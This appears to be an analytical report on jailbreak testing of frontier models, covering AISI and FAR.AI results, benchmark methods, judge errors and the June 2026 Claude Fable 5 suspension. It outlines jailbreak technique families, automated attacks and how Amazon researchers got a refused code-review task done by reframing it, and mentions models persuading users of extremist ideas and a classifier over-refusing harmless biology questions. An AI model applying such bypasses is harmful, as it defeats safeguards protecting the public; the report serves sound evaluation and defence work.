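| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, safeguards as first tested | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so the safeguards caused nearly all of the drop in the success rate to 10%, and then to zero. But the zero applies only to this one attack, and the institute was finding others.

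The testers' success in cybersecurity is not surprising. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the high-risk cyber cases. These examples do not represent ordinary traffic, but attackers have good reason to look for difficult cases.

### What testers found in GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Four private organisations again tested the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), none found a jailbreak that met its criteria.

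This result looks much better than July's, but the tests differed. For Astra, a jailbreak first had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid, and then leave the model capable enough to do the task. To rate the severity of a cyber jailbreak, OpenAI screened it on part of ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit development, and then ran the whole benchmark. An attack that unlocked some forbidden help but made the model less capable could fail these criteria. OpenAI told the testers which stage had blocked them. Its list of what they could see does not include the monitor's reasoning, which was on the list for GPT-5.6.

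The jailbreak-testing section of the Astra card also does not describe any attack by the UK AI Security Institute, which had broken GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards in every round. Without results from the same testers on both models, readers cannot tell from the two cards how much longer Astra's safeguards would hold.

OpenAI staff, who could see both the monitor policies and the model's reasoning, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The company put fixes in place and was still testing them at launch. But neither the cyber jailbreaks reported for earlier models nor systematic variations on known attacks produced a successful exploit on the benchmark. The fixes for known attacks seem to have lasted from one model to the next, which helps protect against people who copy jailbreaks from others.

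Better refusal training accounts for part of the improvement. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the most severe biology requests, Astra refused 98.2% and Sol 10.3%. OpenAI ran these tests without the outer safeguards. Its attacker models had written the prompts to get past GPT models, so low scores for the older ones were expected. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise one attacker's style, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker not used in training.

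SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested how Astra's safeguards handled harmful and harmless biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. SecureBio had noted in its earlier test that answers to requests that should have been refused vary a good deal in how risky they are.

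The UK AI Security Institute says its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. These tests were harder than one in which an outside partner tried 30 public techniques on Claude Fable 5 without success.

### What time-to-jailbreak measures

The number of hours it takes to break safeguards depends on the attackers and the test conditions as well as on the safeguards. Hours are an appealing measure because they reflect the effort an attack takes and are easy to understand. Davies calls them rough and says that his team is working on better measures.

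These times depend partly on chance. A team that finds jailbreaks in a system at a constant average rate of one every seven hours would still succeed within two hours about a quarter of the time, and would need more than 14 hours about one time in seven. A difference between ten minutes and seven hours is unlikely to be luck alone. But the difference between seven hours for an unnamed system in 2025 and six hours for GPT-5.5 means almost nothing, especially since the first concerned biology and the second cyberattacks.

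The attackers' skill matters at least as much. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the one that took seven hours. But once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, a novice needs only the time it takes to find and copy it, as in the ten-minute test. Time-to-jailbreak measures how long the first attacker takes to discover a jailbreak, but everyone else may be able to skip that work until the developer fixes the flaw. How quickly developers learn of new jailbreaks and fix them therefore matters as much as the time-to-jailbreak.

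Experts also improve with practice. OpenAI prefers to hire the same private teams for successive launches because they already know its policies and safeguards, and bring methods from earlier tests. If such a team takes six hours to break each of two successive models, the second may well have better safeguards. Davies says that over two years of testing, his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever developers strengthened their defences. He thinks the problem is far from solved against dedicated attackers.

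Help from the developer shortens the time further. For tests of its biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off selected safeguards and enforcement measures so that testers could examine one part at a time. An outsider would have to infer much of this from blocked requests, and might lose an account in the process. An equally skilled criminal would therefore need more time than the institute did.

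There is still good reason to give this help, because the tests are designed mainly to find flaws that the developer can fix. A developer learns more from a tester who uses inside knowledge to find ten flaws than from one who spends the week working out which filter blocked them. The extra access is misleading only when people treat the resulting hours as a forecast of how long real attacks would take.

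A limited testing period can make safeguards look stronger than they are. If four teams find nothing in a few weeks, they have shown only that a jailbreak is hard to find in that time with their methods. A well-funded group could keep trying for as long as the model is on sale, and could also use techniques that others publish.

Automation may make hours of human work a poor measure of how well safeguards hold. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attack reported as two hours of expert work may also have involved a program searching overnight, with a large computing cost and thousands of blocked requests, any of which might have alerted the developer. Comparing automated attacks would require at least their computing cost, number of attempts and hours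 of human work.

Even the computing figures are incomplete. For example, OpenAI reports over 700,000 GPU-hours of searching for GPT-5.6 and about 200,000 for one measured part of its Astra testing, but the Astra figure leaves out the computation that the attacking models used. OpenAI also says its newer attackers get more out of each GPU-hour. The smaller number therefore does not mean that Astra was tested less or was easier to break.

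### Jailbreaks in real misuse

Evidence about real attackers is much thinner than evidence from tests. An AI Frontiers article cites reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, trains members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons, design new explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. The article also says Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

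These accounts show that dangerous groups are interested in jailbreaks and that at least one kind of criminal has used them, but they do not show how much the models helped. A group may train its members in a technique that does not work, and a fluent answer about a weapon may be wrong. The article also does not identify the models or describe any response by their developers, so neither case can be counted as a success or a failure for a particular safeguard.

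The tests suggest that such groups would have the best chance with requests outside biology, such as help planning an attack with conventional weapons. The model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse took about ten minutes on other harmful requests. OpenAI's two-stage monitor for GPT-5.6 checks specifically for biological, chemical and cybersecurity content. For other requests, OpenAI relies more on the model's refusals and on account bans, which come only afterwards.

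No single developer can prevent all such misuse, because attackers can switch to models with weaker safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute still sees value in strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems, because they delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and easy to get. The delay is temporary, since the cost of building a model with any given capability has fallen quickly, but it gives defenders time to use the same capability and governments time to prepare for its wider spread.

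## Benchmarks and minimum standards for comparing models

Expert testing is a poor basis for comparing different developers' models because its results depend heavily on who the testers are and how much help they get. Benchmarks are better for this because every model faces the same attacks. A jailbreak benchmark consists of a set of harmful requests, a set of attacks that disguise them, a judge that marks each answer as harmful or harmless, and a rule for turning these marks into a score.

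Averaging attack success rates can hide the most dangerous failures. If a benchmark combines 100 harmful requests with ten attacks, and 120 of the 1,000 answers are harmful, the attack success rate is 12%. Each attack may have worked on 12 requests, or one attack may have worked on all 100 while the other nine worked on 20 between them. The average is the same, but in the second case an attacker has a universal jailbreak. MLCommons reports averages, while FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks.

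### MLCommons and the Resilience Gap

MLCommons released version 0.5 of its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. For text models, MLCommons starts with 1,200 public prompts in twelve risk categories and measures how safely a model responds when nobody is trying to trick it. It then applies widely known jailbreaks and measures again. The Resilience Gap is the drop between the two scores:

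Resilience Gap = safety score without jailbreaks − safety score under attack

In a hypothetical example, a model that responds safely to 1,140 of the 1,200 prompts scores 95%. If it responds safely to 75% under attack, its Resilience Gap is 20 percentage points.

MLCommons tested 39 models against familiar jailbreaks, and all scored worse than they did without them. This result alone does not measure how much worse.

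A model with a small gap between its normal safety score and its score under attack can still be unsafe. A model whose score falls from 70% to 65% has a gap of only five points, but it is much less safe under attack than one whose score falls from 99% to 85%. Anyone comparing models needs the score under attack as well as the gap.

Errors by the judge also distort the gap. Suppose that, both with and without jailbreaks, the judge had the same error rates as AILuminate's early judge, which missed 17.1% of unsafe answers and marked 29.7% of safe ones as unsafe. The model in the example would then score about 68% without jailbreaks and 57% under attack, an apparent gap of 11 points instead of the real 20. If the judge made more mistakes on some attacks than on others, the gap could be wrong in either direction.

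MLCommons's version 0.7, from February 2026, is a method for building benchmarks and contains no new ranking of models. MLCommons recommends checking the judge separately on each family of attacks, because a judge can be accurate overall but consistently wrong about one family. The method also sorts single-prompt attacks by how they manipulate the model, and assigns each attack to exactly one category.

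Sorting the attacks matters because an informal collection can contain many versions of the same trick. If a test has 90 role-play attacks and ten cipher attacks, a model that resists all the role-play and none of the ciphers scores 90%, but it would score 50% if the two categories counted equally. MLCommons still has to build and check attacks for every category, and plans to publish code that lets others regenerate them. Testers can use version 0.7 to better describe what a benchmark covers, but it is not yet a basis for choosing which model to buy.

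### How FAR.AI built its attacks

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe a much more demanding test of fewer models. They broke known jailbreaks down into 67 techniques:

- 23 ways of framing a harmful request, for example as a gap to fill in a fictitious document
- 21 additions, such as an invented persona or a false claim of authority
- 17 ways of transforming the content, such as encoding the text or turning it into an image
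- 6 follow-up messages

FAR.AI took most of the techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and developed a few itself. It usually rewrote the published prompts, because developers tend to block the exact wording of a well-known jailbreak.

The techniques can combine into more than 100 million attacks. FAR.AI drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The team used 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests openly state a harmful aim, and the rest are technical questions that few people would have a harmless reason to ask. Two outside experts reviewed each technical question and disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous and legitimate work overlap more.

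Running every attack on every request against four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so the team tested in three rounds. In the first, which took 240,000 attempts, an attack had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain. It then had to succeed on half of 24 new requests, and finally on at least 75% of the domain's full set, or 54 of 72. The first round should miss few effective attacks, since one that works 75% of the time would pass it about 97% of the time if the judge made no mistakes.

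### Two models broke and two held

These are the results from July 2026. An attack counts as universal if it passed the final round in at least one domain:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
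| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Chance in drawing the random attacks cannot explain differences this large. Allowing for sampling error, about 5% to 8% of all possible combinations would be universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and about 1% to 3% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expertise made an even bigger difference, with 77% of the expert-designed attacks universal on Grok. Random and designed attacks did well in the same domains, so the red-teamer seems to have exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, only more efficiently.

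F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), a separate ranking by a security company, also put Claude Fable 5 at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. This agreement makes it less likely that the order of those two models depends on a quirk of FAR.AI's method.

The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models, which fits the evidence that separate classifiers provide much of the protection. When Timm and colleagues sent harmful requests without any jailbreak, Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before the model produced an answer, but almost none in the other four domains. Grok's service blocked more than 80% in biology, about 39% in chemistry and less than 10% elsewhere. Both companies seem to have put their strongest filters around biology, and both models could be jailbroken in the domains with weaker filters.

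GPT-5.6 Sol is an exception to this pattern. Its service blocked almost no plain chemistry requests at that stage, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak there either. Its refusal training, or safeguards that act later, must have stopped the attacks.

Claude Fable 5's service blocked every plain harmful request in all five domains, but at the time of the test, its biology classifier also blocked almost every harmless biology question. FAR.AI's ranking does not count refusals of harmless requests, so a company can improve its position by making a model less useful. Scale AI's Fortress avoids this by scoring both how models respond to harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones.

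GPT-5.6 Sol's clean result is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's discovery of universal cyber jailbreaks in the same model, because the institute's experts could adapt their attacks and had inside information.

### What the Minimal Standard requires

Version 1.0 of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires that no known or easily discovered combination of the techniques it lists can reliably make a model give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can choose how to achieve this, but Timm and colleagues recommend several layers, including input and output filters, probes, and monitoring of the model's reasoning. They also recommend training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's.

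The argument for this minimum standard is that other companies already meet it. If two developers sell models that withstand these attacks, a third cannot easily claim that the problem is unsolvable. This argument is persuasive when applied to Google and SpaceXAI, which have the money to build similar safeguards, but less so when applied to a small company, because the best safeguards in the test took more than a year of repeated work.

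FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard. That would give developers a strong reason to meet it, but also a reason to train against the listed techniques without fixing the broader weakness. FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks change, which would make it harder to meet the standard this way.

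FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Neither the paper nor the announcement includes a reply from the companies. An earlier case suggests that private reports can help. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes how FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade users of extremist ideas. Newer versions tried to do this much less often, in some cases by more than 50 percentage points, although the companies may already have been working on the problem.

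A ranking like this also goes out of date quickly. The expert-designed attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model was no better in the other domains. FAR.AI intends to update the leaderboard with each major release. All four companies have released newer models since July, so the July results are a poor guide to the models on sale in December.

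### Where the dollar figures come from

FAR.AI's best-known results are the costs of finding a universal jailbreak, which were $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,200 for the other two models. Timm and colleagues calculated the first two figures by dividing what they spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that they spent a total of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

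In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the $58 average cost of developing an attack on Grok covers any attack that was universal in at least one domain. Most attacks from the random search worked in only one domain, and none was universal in biology, so the paper does not support its claim that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested.

A simple average also counts near-copies of one jailbreak as separate finds, while an attacker may need only one. The paper therefore includes a second estimate, for an attacker who tries candidates in random order. This attacker tests each one on eight requests, runs the promising ones on about 100 more, and stops when one proves universal:

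cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-copies

The two methods give quite different prices. Biology is left out for Grok and Gemini, because the random search found nothing there:

| Model | Average spend per universal jailbreak | Estimated cost of finding one, by domain |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307 to $581 |
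| Claude Fable 5 | None found | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | Above $14,200 |

Grok's weakest domain also depends on the method. Of the four domains, cyber is the cheapest by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive by the second method, at $206.

The $14,200 comes from the second method, so comparing it with $58 mixes two kinds of estimate. Using only the second method, breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least 69 to 139 times as much as breaking Grok, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as breaking Gemini. If the attacker skips the quick screening, the minimum gap between Gemini and the two strongest models shrinks to between two and eight times. FAR.AI's claim that the gap is more than a hundredfold therefore depends on the method. The models rank in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

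All these prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Somebody starting from scratch would have to build it or search by hand.

### What zero successes can prove

A test that finds nothing can still limit how common successful attacks are. Suppose that a randomly drawn attack has a probability *p* of being a universal jailbreak. The chance that *N* independent draws all fail is:

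(1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is large, a long run of failures is unlikely. The convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 333 attacks on average to find one that works. FAR.AI uses the same bound to put a minimum price on jailbreaking the models it could not break.

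The $14,200 minimum therefore mostly reflects how many attacks FAR.AI ran. If FAR.AI had run ten times as many and still found nothing, the minimum would have been about ten times higher. The figure is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for biology on Grok and Gemini, so it cannot be used to rank their safety in those cases. It is also a minimum for the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less. At a success rate of 0.3%, about one attacker in four would find a universal jailbreak within the first 100 tries.

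A rate below 0.3% can still leave many jailbreaks. FAR.AI's techniques combine into more than 100 million attacks, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. An expert who knows which combinations tend to work does not have to search at random. The red-teamer's 500 failed attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore useful evidence, but the rule of three does not apply to them because they were not chosen at random.

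The rule also doesn't apply to attacks outside the pool. A technique invented tomorrow could not have been among the 1,000 draws, and it might work every time. FAR.AI left out all methods that adapt an attack to the model's responses, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them on this scale would have cost too much, although they are the methods most likely to break a well-defended model.

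A model with a count of zero universal jailbreaks may still have given harmful answers. An attack that worked on 50 of the 72 requests in a domain would have fallen below the cut-off and not been counted.

### When the judge is wrong

Researchers used to score many jailbreaks by checking whether the answer began with something like "Sure, I can help with that". In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explains that this no longer works because OpenAI now trains its models to respond helpfully while leaving out the dangerous part. For example, a request for help with explosives may get a friendly answer that lists licensed pyrotechnicians.

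FAR.AI uses a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge whether an attack succeeded. To count as a success, the answer must comply with the request, address the attacker's actual goal, and contain at least half of the harmful points on a list written for that request. Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 answers by hand. Timm and colleagues report that the automated judge matched their labels for 89% of the answers, marked 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful, and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

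These errors make the positive results more trustworthy than the negative ones. The judge would have to wrongly count dozens of answers to the same attack as successes to report a false universal jailbreak, which is very unlikely at an error rate of 2.3%. But if the judge misses 23.6% of successes, an attack that works on 90% of requests scores about 69% and falls below the 75% cut-off.

In biology, the judge missed a third of the successes. At that rate, even an attack that worked on every request would score only about 67%. This may partly explain why the judge found no universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok and Gemini. The effect is probably smaller than this calculation suggests, since the strongest attacks tend to produce fuller answers that are easier to recognise, and the same judge did find ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3.

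Judge error is a less likely explanation for the clean results of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the red team checked 100 answers from each of two predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks. The check also gives some reassurance that the judge, an OpenAI model, did not favour other OpenAI models.

Neither the automated judge nor the people who labelled the answers checked whether the instructions would work, so even a perfect judge of compliance would not measure how dangerous the answers were. In later editions, FAR.AI plans to test how capable models remain after being jailbroken.

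### Single prompts and whole conversations

FAR.AI's attacks consist of one message and sometimes a scripted follow-up, and version 0.7 of the MLCommons method covers only single prompts, but real users can respond to what the model says. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that a paper Anthropic published on 13 November 2026 criticises reliance on single prompts and refusal rates.

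Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user in a conversation with the model being tested. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation reveals a romance scam. Anthropic also wants tests to count unnecessary refusals.

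Attack success rates can differ greatly between single prompts and conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's tests of 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks that ran over several messages. The success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% on single prompts to 73% in conversations. Against GPT-5.4 it rose from a few per cent to nearly 25%, and against Anthropic's models from a few per cent to between 11% and 16%.

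Models weakened by different amounts in conversations, so single prompts did not rank them correctly. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly on single prompts, but conversational attacks succeeded against it only about 8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. Against Grok 4.1 Fast, 88% of conversational attacks succeeded with its reasoning mode off, and about half as many with it on, so a score for that model means little unless the setting is reported.

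Conversations, however, are harder to compare than single prompts. When a simulated user improvises, two models no longer face identical attacks, and a longer conversation gives each model more chances to fail. A model with a 2% chance of failure per answer would fail at least once in about a third of 20-answer conversations. Testers therefore have to fix and report the number of messages, and repeat each conversation enough times to average out the variation. MLCommons chose single prompts partly because they are easier to reproduce. Realism is worth the extra noise when a developer is trying to find weaknesses, but for a public ranking it is probably best to report both kinds of test separately, as Cisco did.

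### Gray Swan's chemical and biological scores

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, combines both kinds of attack. Its chemical and biological benchmarks cover 54 models. The scores are the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards, and Gray Swan gives these for three models released in November:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
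| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

All three did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry, although FAR.AI had found biology to be the best-defended domain. The models are newer than those FAR.AI tested, and the requests and attacks are different, so this does not show that biology safeguards have weakened. Comparisons within one column are much easier to interpret than comparisons between columns.

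These rates are per attempt, so a persistent attacker is more likely to succeed. iAfrica reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure. But one success may mean only one harmful answer, far less than a universal jailbreak. GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% and the zero FAR.AI recorded for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore measure different things, and the newer model is not necessarily weaker.

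Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions. In the one it held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to try to break models and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, succeeded at all, with an average of about 133 successes each. The average success rate is therefore a poor description of both the majority who failed and the minority who succeeded repeatedly.

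### Secret questions and evaluators' funding

A model may do well on a public benchmark because its training data included the questions. It may also resist well-known attacks because its developers have blocked those particular prompts. Both effects could raise scores on AILuminate's version 0.5, which uses public prompts and well-known attacks. However, anyone can check and repeat the test because this material is available.

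Gray Swan keeps its questions private, which protects the scores but means outsiders must trust that the questions are sensible. Scale AI compromises by publishing 500 of the roughly 1,000 prompts in its Fortress benchmark. Researchers can inspect the public half, and a model that scores much higher on it than on the private half was probably trained on the published prompts. FAR.AI publishes its method but shares the details of successful jailbreaks only with governments, developers and established researchers.

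Much of the funding for evaluators comes from companies with an interest in the results. MLCommons is a consortium that includes companies. Gray Swan does private evaluations for AI developers and then ranks their models publicly. According to Gray Swan (2026), it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, but does not list chemical and biological subjects among those 12. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last in the November competition, so the partnership evidently did not prevent Gray Swan from publishing a poor result for Nvidia.

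FAR.AI is a non-profit, but it too draws on experience of red-teaming the leading developers' models, and its paper's acknowledgements name no funder. Cisco and F5 sell security products and stand to gain when customers worry about AI models. None of this shows that anyone altered a score. Bias is more likely to enter through choices that look technical, such as which attacks to include, whether to count harmless refusals and where to put the cut-off. Publishing results under several reasonable choices, as Timm and colleagues did for their cost estimates, lets readers see whether a ranking depends on those choices.

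## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, a single reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic took both offline. The government treated the jailbreak as a threat to national security, while Anthropic called it minor. Many press accounts of the dispute rely on unnamed sources. The table separates those sources' claims from what documents or named people confirm.

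| Date | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners | The government knew of the release in advance and did not object |
| By 12 June | The government learns of a report by Amazon researchers | Amazon and at least five other companies warn officials |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models |
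| 26 June | Commerce lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 | Talks are moving towards a release of Fable 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |

### From release to shutdown

Before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak. At launch, the company warned that narrow jailbreaks were likely.

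The first public claim of a jailbreak came within days. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator said he had used several AI agents to get forbidden cybersecurity and chemistry content. Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. However, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

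A private report from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, had far greater consequences. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites unnamed sources who say that Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the five companies had also found the bypass, but does not name them. Amazon says it does not share details of its security discussions with governments.

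Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials tried to persuade the company for nearly 24 hours. That would mean they contacted Anthropic almost as soon as Amazon called them.

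The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, even inside the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy obtained by Bloomberg, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

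Lawyers found the order unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it require a licence when military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia might obtain an item. Commerce had not previously treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and it had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

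### What the Amazon researchers did

The most detailed account of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris says she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it.

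By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code. They turned the results into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked, which took several manual steps.

If this description is accurate, the researchers already knew about every software flaw in the experiment. In that case, the experiment did not show Fable 5 discovering an unknown vulnerability in real software, although some press reports said the bypass made such discoveries possible.

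Anthropic's account became less reassuring over time. In its first public defence, on 12 June, it said it had seen the technique identify "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and did not mention any exploit code. On 30 June, it acknowledged that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This code may be one of the scripts Moussouris describes, since people commonly test a repair by checking whether an attack still works. Even so, demonstrating an exploit is closer to an attack than pointing out a flaw is.

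Anthropic tried to reproduce the results with other models. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Those three also produced the exploit demonstration, as did the five other models Anthropic tested on it: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.4. Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model, so the demonstration evidently did not require a model as capable as Fable 5.

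These tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because they only involved flaws that weak models can find. The same request might lead Fable 5 to flaws that only a stronger model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but it does not describe trying the technique on harder code.

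### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, gave the administration's account on X the day after the shutdown. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). He said the government had imposed the controls reluctantly and wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the problem.

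A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. Both sides' accounts imply that Anthropic declined to take Fable 5 down when officials first asked, so the disagreement is about whether it also refused to fix the problem. Anthropic said on Friday evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence, which would have made a fix hard to start. But Anthropic also said in that statement that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order, and it knew enough by then to call the problem narrow.

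Sacks also argued that a jailbreak that let people operate Mythos had to be serious, because Anthropic had itself promoted the model as a cyberweapon that needed regulation. This argument has some merit because Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. But it holds only if the bypass gave access to the dangerous abilities. The descriptions by Moussouris and Anthropic suggest that it did not, and the administration has not published evidence that it did.

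*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the government also suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) gives a different version, in which the group had used Amazon's jailbreak. The difference matters because better classifiers on Fable 5 would not keep out somebody with access to Mythos itself. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it and that it prohibits the use of its products from within China. No public evidence supports either version.

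The administration and Anthropic already distrusted each other. Earlier in 2026, the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for Pentagon contractors, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic was contesting the label in court. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the export controls. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks some models may warrant such controls, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility towards Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives.

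### What independent experts said

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the letter had more than 40 signatories by the evening of Sunday 14 June, including security executives from several large companies. The signatories argued that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi could do the same things, and that the order took the best tools away from defenders without a real risk to justify it.

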